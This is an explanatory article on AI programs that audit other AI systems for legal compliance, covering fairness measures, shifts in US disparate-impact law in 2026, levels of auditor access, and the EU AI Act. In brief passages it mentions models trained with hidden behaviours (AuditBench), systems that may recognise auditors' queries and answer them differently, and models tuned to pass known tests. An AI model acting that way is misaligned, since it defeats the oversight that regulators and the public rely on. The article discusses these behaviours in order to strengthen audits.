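# Using AI Oversight Programs to Audit Opaque AI Systems for Legal Compliance

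## Why auditors would need AI programs to check AI decisions

An AI oversight program is software, usually itself built with AI, that checks whether another AI system follows the law. Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to lend money, screen job applicants, drive cars and trade securities. Anti-discrimination law, traffic law and market-abuse law still apply to those activities, but auditors and inspectors learned to check compliance by questioning employees, reading files and taking machines apart. When a trained model makes the decision, there may be no employee to question, and the file may contain only some inputs and a score.

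AI use is widespread in British finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI in a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that work through a task in several steps, though mostly to support decisions that people still made. In the 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

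### Three features that defeat inspection

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argue in *Keeping AI Legal* that auditors, accountants, inspectors and police can no longer check whether AI systems comply with the law without AI programs of their own. They give three reasons: AI systems make many choices on their own, people cannot follow how they make those choices, and the systems change as they learn.

The Etzionis call a system autonomous if it responds to its surroundings without a human directing it at that moment, and may go beyond what its programmers laid down. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its own speed and following distance. If it learns from other cars, and they speed, it may learn to speed too. The Etzionis describe a California policeman who stopped a Google car for driving too slowly, and ask whom he could have cited: the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the computer.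 Auditors have a problem even before anyone is held responsible, because they can no longer tell what the car will do by reading the programmers' instructions.

A check made in advance can also become outdated as a system learns. The Etzionis conclude that nobody can certify a self-driving car before it takes to the road and then assume its guidance system will stay the same. This applies less to many other systems, since a company may train a model, freeze it, and replace it every few months. But the old certificate doesn't cover the new model either. The FCA found in 2026 that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

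Most of the argument depends on the remaining point, opacity. In a companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the Etzionis use a classification of three sources of opacity by Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley. John Danaher explains the three sources with examples in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

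One source of opacity is secrecy. Owners keep a system closed because it is a trade secret, or because people who knew the rules could game them. Google has both reasons to guard its formula for ranking search results. Another source is lack of technical knowledge. Most people cannot read source code, so publishing it would help few of them understand the system. The last is complexity and scale. Large teams build programs out of older programs, and a machine-learning system builds its own rules from examples that may number in the billions and have thousands of properties each. Even the people who built such a system may not understand how it works.

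Only opacity caused by a system's complexity and scale makes a real case for an AI overseer. A change in the law can open a secret system, and Danaher suggests appointing auditors with a right to inspect it, much as regulators examine new drugs. A hired programmer can read ordinary code. Neither measure helps much when a model's own builders cannot say why it rejected a particular applicant. Secrecy hampers an oversight program as badly as it hampers a person, since both need something to examine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper that extends Burrell's scheme to AI governance, adds further sources of opacity, including strategic behaviour by the system under oversight.

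In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people exaggerate the problem of technical opacity. Whoever chooses an algorithm to deploy also chooses how opaque it will be, and choosing a more explainable model often reduces performance only slightly. Even when nobody can follow the calculation, a company can still disclose the system's objective, its training data, and its error rate. This is a fair criticism of the Etzionis, who write as if opacity were inherent in AI. A regulator could require simpler models or fuller disclosure before requiring oversight programs.

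Disclosure also has limits, because someone still has to go through several million training records. And some faults may not come from any single part of a system. *AgentFairBench*, a 2026 test of discrimination by AI agents, cites a simulation in which several agents scored credit together and produced a bias that no single agent accounted for.

### Two banks

The Etzionis make their case with an imagined lawsuit. A bank has used an AI program for three years to grant or refuse loans. When it selected the program, it stipulated that the software must not use race or any stand-in for race, such as zip code. Plaintiffs show the court that the program turned down Black applicants whose credit scores were as good as, or better than, those of white applicants it approved. The court finds discrimination but still has to decide who is responsible. The bank may have secretly told its programmers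 to use race, or the program may have found in the data that race was an efficient substitute for other things, such as class, education and geography. The Etzionis say an expert witness would tell the court that no human being can read the program to find out, and that the program kept no record of its steps.

Two applicants with the same credit score can differ in income, existing debt or the size of the loan they want, and a lender may lawfully weigh all of these. Different decisions on applicants with matching scores are therefore suspicious, but they don't prove a violation. The bank has no record of the program's internal arithmetic, but it can store every application and outcome, and an auditor can learn a good deal from those.

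An imaginary bank's loan program approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% of applicants from group B. Anyone with the records can quickly compute that difference, but explaining it is harder. Applicants from group B may have lower incomes on average, the program may be using some detail that reveals group membership, or it may have learned from the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, a strong disparity of this sort would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the bank could rebut with a good explanation. They also point out that a company can publish such figures without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the system.

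Suppose also that the bank bought its program from a software company. That company is the *provider*, the business that builds an AI system and supplies it to others. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system on real people. A bank that wrote its own program would be both. The distinction matters to an auditor because the provider has the model and its training data, while the deployer has the applications and the outcomes.

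### Operational programs and oversight programs

The Etzionis propose dividing the field of AI in two. *Operational programs* do tasks such as driving a car or deciding on a loan. *Oversight programs*, which the Etzionis call "AI Guardians", review the operational programs and keep their decisions within the law. The two articles describe several roles for oversight programs.

An interrogator program finds out why something happened. In the Etzionis' example, a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan, and the interrogator establishes whether the program used records illegally obtained from a hospital or inferred the illness from the patient's purchases of a wig, a great deal of soap and vitamin supplements. The Etzionis believe an interrogator could also tell deliberate abuse from accidental abuse, which is a much bolder claim. An auditor program looks for patterns, such as financial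 planning software steering its users towards investments in which its developers have a stake. A monitor program constantly checks a self-driving car's speed and its distance from other cars, and unlike a passenger it does not tire.

The remaining roles are closer to administration. An inspector reviews the programs that guard a computer network and follows up on break-ins. An enforcer, which appears only in the companion article, can act on what it finds. For example, if hackers keep getting into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer warns the contractor. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends the contractor's security clearance.

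The articles describe what these programs would do but say little about how any of them would work. The companion article asks AI researchers to put the subject on their agenda. It argues that an overseer need not be smarter than what it oversees, since a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring it protects. *Keeping AI Legal*, however, expects the guardians to grow smarter as operational programs do. Some guardians would serve the makers and owners of the operational programs, and others would serve courts and the police.

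Etzioni and Etzioni claim two advantages for such programs over human inspectors. The first is that the programs have no motives or interests of their own, and are therefore much less likely to violate the privacy or intellectual property of those they review. A human examiner might sell a customer list or carry a trade secret to a competitor. But this argument leaves out the interests of the people who build and pay for the program, and those of the bank if it chooses its own overseer. A program can also leak data without having a motive.

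The second claimed advantage is that the programs would need "only a tiny fraction of the resources and time" of a human doing the same job. The Etzionis offer no figures, and whether the claim holds depends on the job. In an *audit*, someone checks a system against a stated standard and reports the result. With *query access*, or black-box access, the auditor can only send the system inputs and see its outputs. An auditor with query access to the bank's program would send it loan applications and count the approvals in each group.

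That count takes more applications than one might expect. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, a 2026 paper on audits of language models, notes that a precise estimate requires many queries per group, and that the queries must resemble the population the system actually serves. The true gap at the imaginary bank is 15 percentage points. With 100 applications from each group, the measured gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way at 95% confidence. With 1,000 from each group, the margin falls to about 4 points. Sending the applications is cheap, but writing realistic ones may be expensive.

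Auditors can reduce the cost of an audit by choosing queries more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can*, a 2026 paper on query-efficient audits, describes a method that starts with a small sample and then concentrates on the inputs that most affect the fairness estimate, narrowing the estimate's upper and lower bounds. *AgentFairBench* cites work on this problem that needed up to 40 times fewer queries than stratified sampling, which draws cases from each subgroup. So the Etzionis may well be right that programs are cheaper at counting, but these figures don't cover the cost of an interrogator.

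### Why the idea is now practical

In 2016 an AI auditor would have needed purpose-built software for nearly every task. Language models have changed that because they can read and write ordinary prose, and much of an audit consists of reading, devising tests and writing up the results. Regulators have started to build on them. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), described exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where the FCA's data run to a billion rows a day. One such agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). This agent will help enforce the law, but it falls short of the Etzionis' scheme because it examines what firms report, not the AI programs they run.

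Researchers have built systems that resemble the proposed oversight programs. *AutoODD*, a 2025 paper on automated testing, gives a language-model agent a description of what a closed system is supposed to do and a way to send it test cases. The agent proposes a case, observes the result, updates a statistical estimate of where failures are likely, and uses that estimate to choose the next case. At the end it summarises the failures in plain words. *AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that investigate AI systems, tested them on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agents did best with tools that used only a model's inputs and outputs. This is encouraging for auditors who can only query a system, though hidden behaviours in a chatbot are not the same as unlawful lending.

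AI agents can also interpret legal text. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, a 2026 paper on Canadian and Quebec law, describes an agent that compares a statement with the relevant provisions. A human reader must be able to trace its judgment back to the source text. No accepted benchmark existed for that body of law, so measuring the agent's performance was part of the research.

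Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that language models acting alone as judges struggle particularly with rules that stretch over time, such as "if a valid invoice is received it must eventually be paid", where payment may come the next day or months later. Their accuracy falls as the events get further apart and the number of rules grows. When a language model instead read the log and labelled each event (invoice received, payment made), and a conventional logic program applied the rule to the labels, small, cheap models matched or beat the strongest models working alone.

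## Turning a legal rule into something a program can test

An oversight program can check a bank only against a specific test, not against the law as a whole. The test consists of something to measure, a limit to compare the measurement with, and a description of the cases the limit covers. Someone has to derive it from a statute, a regulation or a line of court decisions. If that person misreads the law, the program will repeat the mistake in every decision it checks.

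Some legal rules are harder to turn into a test than others. A speed limit already contains a number. Courts in discrimination cases look at statistics, but no single figure settles the case. Other laws impose duties to keep logs or provide human oversight, and many require only conduct that is "appropriate" or "reasonable".

### Exact limits

To test a speed limit, a program compares the car's speed with the limit at every moment. Whoever writes the test still has to decide how to handle a map that is older than the road sign, errors in the speed reading, and brief violations. If a car reaches 51 km/h in a 50 km/h zone for half a second, few police officers would bother with it, but a program without a tolerance would report it every time.

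Traffic rules about the order of events need a language that can express time. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, in which a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of moments. They tried the rules out on a public dataset. They describe traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined".

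Many traffic codes tell drivers to stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes suddenly. A simplified version in temporal logic looks like this:

G ( (following ∧ ¬recent cut-in) → gap ≥ safe gap )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if so, then". The whole formula means that, at every moment, if the car is following another and nobody has just cut in between them, the gap must be at least the safe gap. The exception gives a driver time to drop back after another car cuts in.

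A program still cannot run this until someone defines the terms. How many seconds does "recent" cover? Plain linear temporal logic has no clock, so a limit in seconds calls for an extension such as metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. The safe gap needs a formula of its own:

safe gap = v₁t + v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a₁ and a₂ are their braking rates, and t is the follower's reaction time. The formula adds the distance the follower covers before braking to the difference between the two braking distances. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the follower's reaction time is one second, the safe gap is 30 metres. If the follower can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the gap grows to about 49 metres, and if its reaction time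 is also two seconds, to about 79 metres. A traffic code that gives no braking rates allows any of these gaps, so the engineer who picks the constants sets the legal limit.

Translating a legal rule into a formula also loses some of the rule's meaning. A formula that is only true or false treats following one metre too closely for a tenth of a second the same as an hour of tailgating, unless the program also records the size and length of each breach. The formula also covers only the exceptions its author thought of, which may not include an ambulance or a police officer waving traffic forward. Researchers have worked on some of these gaps. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, cites formal versions of interstate and intersection rules, work on exceptions to traffic rules, and a system that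 uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. A lawyer still has to read the result.

### Discrimination as a number

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group, without a good enough justification. A test for disparate impact starts with rates of favourable decisions, and Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, define three common measures using a bank that makes loans. Write P(approved | A) for the share of group A's applicants whom the program approves, where A is the group with the higher rate:

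- parity gap = P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)
- impact ratio = P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A)
- equal opportunity gap = P(approved | A and would repay) − P(approved | B and would repay)

A bank that treats the groups alike by these measures scores 0, 1 and 0. The imaginary bank approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so its parity gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 and its impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

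Those two figures do not determine the equal opportunity gap. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group. The table gives two situations that would produce the same approval rates.

| | Situation 1: A | Situation 1: B | Situation 2: A | Situation 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, approved | 560 | 400 | 540 | 420 |
| Others approved | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
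| Total approved | 600 | 450 | 600 | 450 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 90% | 70% |

In situation 1 the equal opportunity gap is zero, and the bank can say that it treats good borrowers alike. In situation 2 the gap is 0.20, and good borrowers from group B have a real complaint. The bank cannot calculate these percentages from its own records, because it learns who repays only from the people it lent to. Anyone who reports an equal opportunity gap for a lender must therefore estimate whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

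Auditors often compare the impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The bank's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, and the bank would have to approve 48% of group B to reach it. Because the guidelines cover employment and not lending, they don't bind the bank here, and auditors use 0.8 only as a benchmark.

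The result can depend on which measure the program uses. A lender that approved 95% of group A and 80% of group B would have the same 15-point parity gap as the bank, but its impact ratio would be 0.84, which passes.

Even in hiring, the guideline has exceptions that a simple comparison with 0.8 would miss. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Agencies also look first at the whole selection process, and usually do not challenge its parts if the whole shows no adverse impact. An auditor who tested only the bank's program would report a ratio of 0.75 even if loan officers had reversed enough of its refusals to raise the final ratio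 to 0.85.

### What the ratio cannot settle

The four-fifths guideline changed meaning when it was put into software. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, written before the recent federal changes, Raghavan and Kim explain that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. Computer scientists then adopted it as a measure of whether a tool complies with the law, but courts have generally refused to treat it that way. A ratio below four-fifths can be enough to open a case, though not always, particularly with few applicants, and a ratio above it does not clear the employer.

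Raghavan and Kim describe how a disparate-impact case over hiring proceeds. The plaintiffs begin with evidence, usually statistical, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The impact ratio is evidence of this kind. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

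In the bank's case, the business-necessity step concerns why the bank's program refuses people. Suppose the program relies heavily on the ratio of an applicant's debts to their income, and applicants from group B have more debt. The bank could show that this ratio predicts default. An oversight program can measure how well the ratio predicts default, but a court decides whether the prediction is good enough.

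The search for an alternative suits software better. A program could train thousands of other models on the bank's data and look for one that has about the same losses but approves, say, 58% of group A and 50% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.86. Someone must decide how close the losses have to be. Suppose defaults rise from 3.0% to 3.1% of loans. The 1978 guidelines ask employers to compare procedures that are "substantially equally valid", which would probably allow the new model. The Justice Department's legal advisers would now require an alternative to be equally effective, taking costs and other burdens into account, which might not allow it. The measurement is the same under both readings, so whoever sets the tolerance in the software is choosing between them.

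### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

That newer reading comes from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June on the main US law against job discrimination. The opinion would also let an employer justify a practice merely by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. The Office bases its position on the Constitution, arguing that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race.

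The change began in April 2025 with an executive order that directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that include disparate-impact liability (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement of such claims in August 2026 (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

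On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule changing its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The rule removed the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact, as the CFPB explains on its page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under the new rule, neutral criteria count as discrimination only when they work as proxies for a protected characteristic "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of that characteristic. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) quotes the new wording.

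The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the CFPB's version of the law, the bank's ratio of 0.75 could have supported a claim before then, but not by itself afterward. An oversight program would now have to look for a proxy and evidence of intent. It can find the proxy in the bank's decisions, for example by checking how well zip code predicts group membership. Evidence of intent is far more likely to be in emails and design documents than in those decisions.

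Two lawsuits may reverse this. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) describes one that fair-housing groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed in Washington in May. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced the other, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed in that state in October.

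The bank also has to consider other laws. Some states enforce their own disparate-impact rules. If the bank makes home loans, it is also subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. A federal appeals court recently let a disparate-impact suit against a credit union proceed, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026).

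In hiring, disparate-impact liability is part of Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, so no agency can repeal it, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The four-fifths guideline has weaker legal standing. *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, and the old text generally stands until the new rule takes effect. Fourteen state attorneys general have affirmed that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. New Jersey has written it into rules that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois will include it in its employment law from June 2027.

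A separate, early-stage EEOC proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep records showing selection rates by race and sex. That could harm auditing more than losing the four-fifths figure, because an auditor can choose another threshold but can't compute an impact ratio without knowing who belongs to which group.

An oversight program for discrimination therefore has to store the legal rule separately from the measurement, along with the rule's date and jurisdiction. It can then report that the ratio was 0.75 and apply the law that was in force where and when each decision was made. A program with 0.8 built into its code could not account for differences in the law between places or over time.

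### Duties to keep records and provide oversight

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on procedure. For high-risk systems, such as programs that assess people's creditworthiness, it requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs, information for users and human oversight. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews these duties and identifies missing and patchy documentation as one of the main obstacles to auditing.

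Software can check part of this easily. If the bank decided 2,000 applications last month and its log holds 1,998 entries, two are missing. A program can also confirm that each entry has a time, a model version and an outcome. These checks don't show that the entries are true or that anyone could reconstruct a decision from them.

Human oversight is harder to test. The program can measure how long a loan officer takes to confirm each refusal and how often they disagree with the system. An officer who confirms 400 refusals a day at eight seconds each is probably not overseeing the system. One who never disagrees may be careless, or the model may be very accurate. An auditor can use these figures to decide whom to interview, but they don't measure whether the officer could understand the system and step in, which is what the duty requires.

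The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and a provider who follows the official ones gains a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them in 2025, but the main standards were still drafts at the end of that year. An auditor should check the status of each standard before auditing against it. Until a standard is final, an auditor has to use the Act's general wording to judge how complete a log must be.

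### "Appropriate" and "reasonable"

When a legislature writes "reasonable" into a law, it leaves part of the decision to a court that will have the facts of a case. A programmer who replaces "reasonable" with a threshold makes that decision early for every case, based on a guess about what courts will do. The threshold may still be sensible, and companies like to know in advance where they stand.

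Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, read Article 10 of the AI Act as requiring datasets to be reasonably free from errors. Suppose a bank's auditor takes this to mean an error rate of at most 1%. The bank has 100,000 training records, and 1,000 of them contain a wrong income figure, so it passes at exactly 1%. But if all 1,000 are among the 10,000 records for group B, 10% of that group's records are wrong, and few people would call that reasonably free from errors. The auditor can add a limit for each group, but someone will then find another case that the limits miss.

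The alternative is to keep the rule's open wording and have a language model compare the facts with the legal text and past decisions. This avoids a crude threshold, but the model's answers are hard to score because legal experts disagree about such cases.

### Can software compute compliance?

Marino and Lane argue that AI systems will soon need algorithms that run throughout their lives to comply with regulation. They cite an estimate that the cost of complying with the AI Act is up to 17% of an AI system's total expense. Their main argument, which does not depend on cost, is that a system may contain dozens of models from different suppliers, too many for human assessors to check between one change and the next. They propose an "Inspector" that diagnoses violations and a "Mechanic" that repairs them, after which the Inspector checks again.

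Marino and Lane partly agree, on practical grounds, with the objection that a legal judgment cannot be reduced to a score. They reject a single overall compliance score because the Mechanic could not act on it. The Inspector should instead name the dataset at fault and the provision it violates. A lawyer could also use that finding because it can be disputed, whereas an overall score of 83% doesn't show which duty the company has broken.

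Raghavan and Kim's objection goes further. In court, a statistical test examines an existing practice. Once developers train a model to pass the test, the test changes their behaviour, and they may pass it without treating anyone better. The imaginary bank could raise its ratio by approving 30 more randomly chosen applicants per thousand from group B, including people who cannot afford the loan. Raghavan and Kim still want developers to measure. They recommend that a firm run several kinds of test before launch, using information that a court will lack years later.

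Automatic repair can itself break the law. A Mechanic told to raise the bank's ratio to 0.8 might lower the passing score for group B alone, which is disparate treatment. New Haven made a similar mistake when it threw out a firefighter promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, searching for a model that narrows the gap between groups could itself be evidence against the bank. A lawyer would need to settle that question before anyone lets the software make the repair.

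## What the oversight program is allowed to see

An oversight program needs data to run these tests, and the company under audit usually holds that data. A bank might share only its published figures, or it might hand over its decision records, its provider's training data and the model itself. The legal questions an auditor can answer depend on what the company shares.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send the system inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the system, such as the probabilities a language model gives to its possible next words. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling a case) and its gradients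 (how a small change in the input would change the output). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers how people built and use the system, including documentation, source code, training data and internal test results.

An auditor can have extensive access to one kind of information and still lack another. Someone with only the weights of the bank's model can't compute the bank's impact ratio, because the ratio depends on who applied. The bank's decision records would be enough to compute it.

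### Looking from outside

An auditor with the least access sees only what reaches the public, such as refusal letters, screenshots or a video of a car running a red light. One item can settle a question about one event. For example, a refusal letter that gives no reason may break a rule that requires one. But a collection of such items can't show how often something happens. Suppose a consumer group gathers 200 of the bank's refusal letters, 130 of them sent to applicants from group B. This doesn't show that the bank refuses group B at a higher rate, because those applicants may have been more willing to share their letters, and nobody outside the bank knows how many people from each group applied.

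With query access, the auditor chooses the cases. It can count approvals, and it can also send the bank's program the same application twice, changing only the zip code. If the decision changes, the zip code caused the change, at least for that applicant. The auditor can't learn from queries whether loan officers later reversed the refusals, whether borrowers repaid, or what anyone at the bank intended.

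*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Query access works for any type of model, and an auditor can repeat queries easily. The results can still differ from how the system behaves in practice, although the paper holds that they are guaranteed to be faithful to it. The bank may connect the auditor to a different version from the one that handles its customers, or its software may recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently.

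### Looking at the company's files

Decision logs record what happened to real applicants. From a year of logs, an auditor can compute the 0.75 ratio, recompute it after the loan officers' reversals, and find the month in which approvals for group B fell. An accurate log may settle a speeding case, but in a lending case it shows only how far the outcomes differed. The log leaves out people who gave up before applying, and its entries are only as accurate as the software that wrote them.

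Documentation is better evidence than query results of what people knew and chose. If the provider's own test found the 15-point gap in March and the provider released the program unchanged in April, the test report proves that the provider knew about the gap, which no query could prove. Such evidence matters more to American lenders now that the CFPB's rule depends on intent. Documents can also settle whether the provider met many of its procedural duties, such as assessing risks before release. They are weak evidence of how the program behaves, because the system a provider describes may differ from the one it built.

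An auditor with access to the training data can determine whether the provider had a right to use it. In the Etzionis' example of the bank and the cancer patient, an auditor searching the data might find the stolen hospital records, while one limited to sending queries could only suspect that they were used. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse content others had overlooked. The data can also suggest where the bank's gap came from, for example if the program learned from loan officers' past decisions rather than from repayments, though this wouldn't prove that the model picked up the officers' prejudices.

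With the weights of a bank's model and the code that runs them, an auditor can rerun a disputed decision and look for what the model learned about each group. If the bank kept a reliable record of its versions, the auditor can also check that this is the model the bank used. Even full access does not show whether the bank had a good business reason for relying on the debt-to-income ratio.

### Is query access enough?

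Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors guess which ones matter and tend to miss rare failures and hidden triggers. Their choice of inputs also affects the result. A developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations drawn from queries alone are often misleading, and the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they made them.

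White-box access helps with some of this. An auditor can use the model's gradients to find inputs that make it fail, which is usually much faster than searching blindly. The auditor can also examine the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only find examples of flattery or fail to find them. If a classifier trained on the chatbot's activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence than a failed search that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to their politics. An auditor could use the same test to look for group membership inside the bank's model. But a weak classifier might miss information that is there, and finding the information doesn't prove that the model uses it.

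How much access an auditor needs depends on whether the law regulates averages or rare events. An auditor that tests 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no violation can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a program that makes a million decisions a year could still break the law almost 1,000 times. That may be tolerable for small errors in loan paperwork but not for a car that fails to detect pedestrians. An impact ratio, by contrast, is an average, and an auditor can measure it from good records or enough realistic queries, without access to the weights.

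Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, but a credit model may take in only a few dozen facts about an applicant, so an auditor can vary each one in turn. Many credit models also consist of decision trees, which don't have useful gradients. Later evidence on language models is mixed. In *AuditBench*, the investigating agents did best with tools that used only inputs and outputs. White-box access helps an auditor little without tools that can make use of it.

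These objections don't undermine the paper's other main recommendation, that auditors should state what access they had and which methods they used. This matters because finding no violation after 1,000 queries is weaker evidence than finding none after a month with the model and its files. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can do harm by giving the public and regulators unwarranted confidence in the system.

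### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of access rights, beginning with logs. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the online text of the record-keeping rule, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The rule lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems. For a loan program, it names purposes for the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation, but does not specify which fields to record, so it does not require the bank to log an applicant's ethnicity.

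The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs as part of the records that financial services law requires. For a company with no such duty, six months could be too short, since a rejected job applicant may not complain until the logs have been deleted.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, enforce the Act. For banks, this is normally the financial supervisor. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives these authorities full access, including through remote tools, to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, so far as their tasks require it. The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets authorities obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 allows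 them to do this remotely. This appears to provide a legal basis for secret test applications, at least where a system is open to the public.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can make with the provider's data and documents, or those checks have proved insufficient.

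Google took a similar position when lobbying on the draft Act in 2021. According to Casper and colleagues, the company claimed without evidence that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

The authority can ask for source code to check the Act's own requirements, which include rules on biased data, but not just to find out whether the bank broke a separate discrimination law. The article also mentions only source code, while most of what a trained model does depends on its weights. Annex VII of the Act explicitly lets the bodies that certify some high-risk systems ask for the trained model and its parameters after other means have failed, but a loan program doesn't go through that certification. An authority that wanted the bank's model would have to argue that "source code" covers the weights, or rely on its general power to require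 technical information.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were late. The main dates for an auditor are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data in tests for bias |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, including most enforcement powers |
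| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

A supervisor has powers over high-risk systems but can hardly use them against the bank until December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems won't apply to a loan program already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. They mostly don't apply to self-driving cars, because vehicle law governs cars separately.

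The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the Act. The Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include many systems that banks provide, which stay with the banks' financial supervisors.

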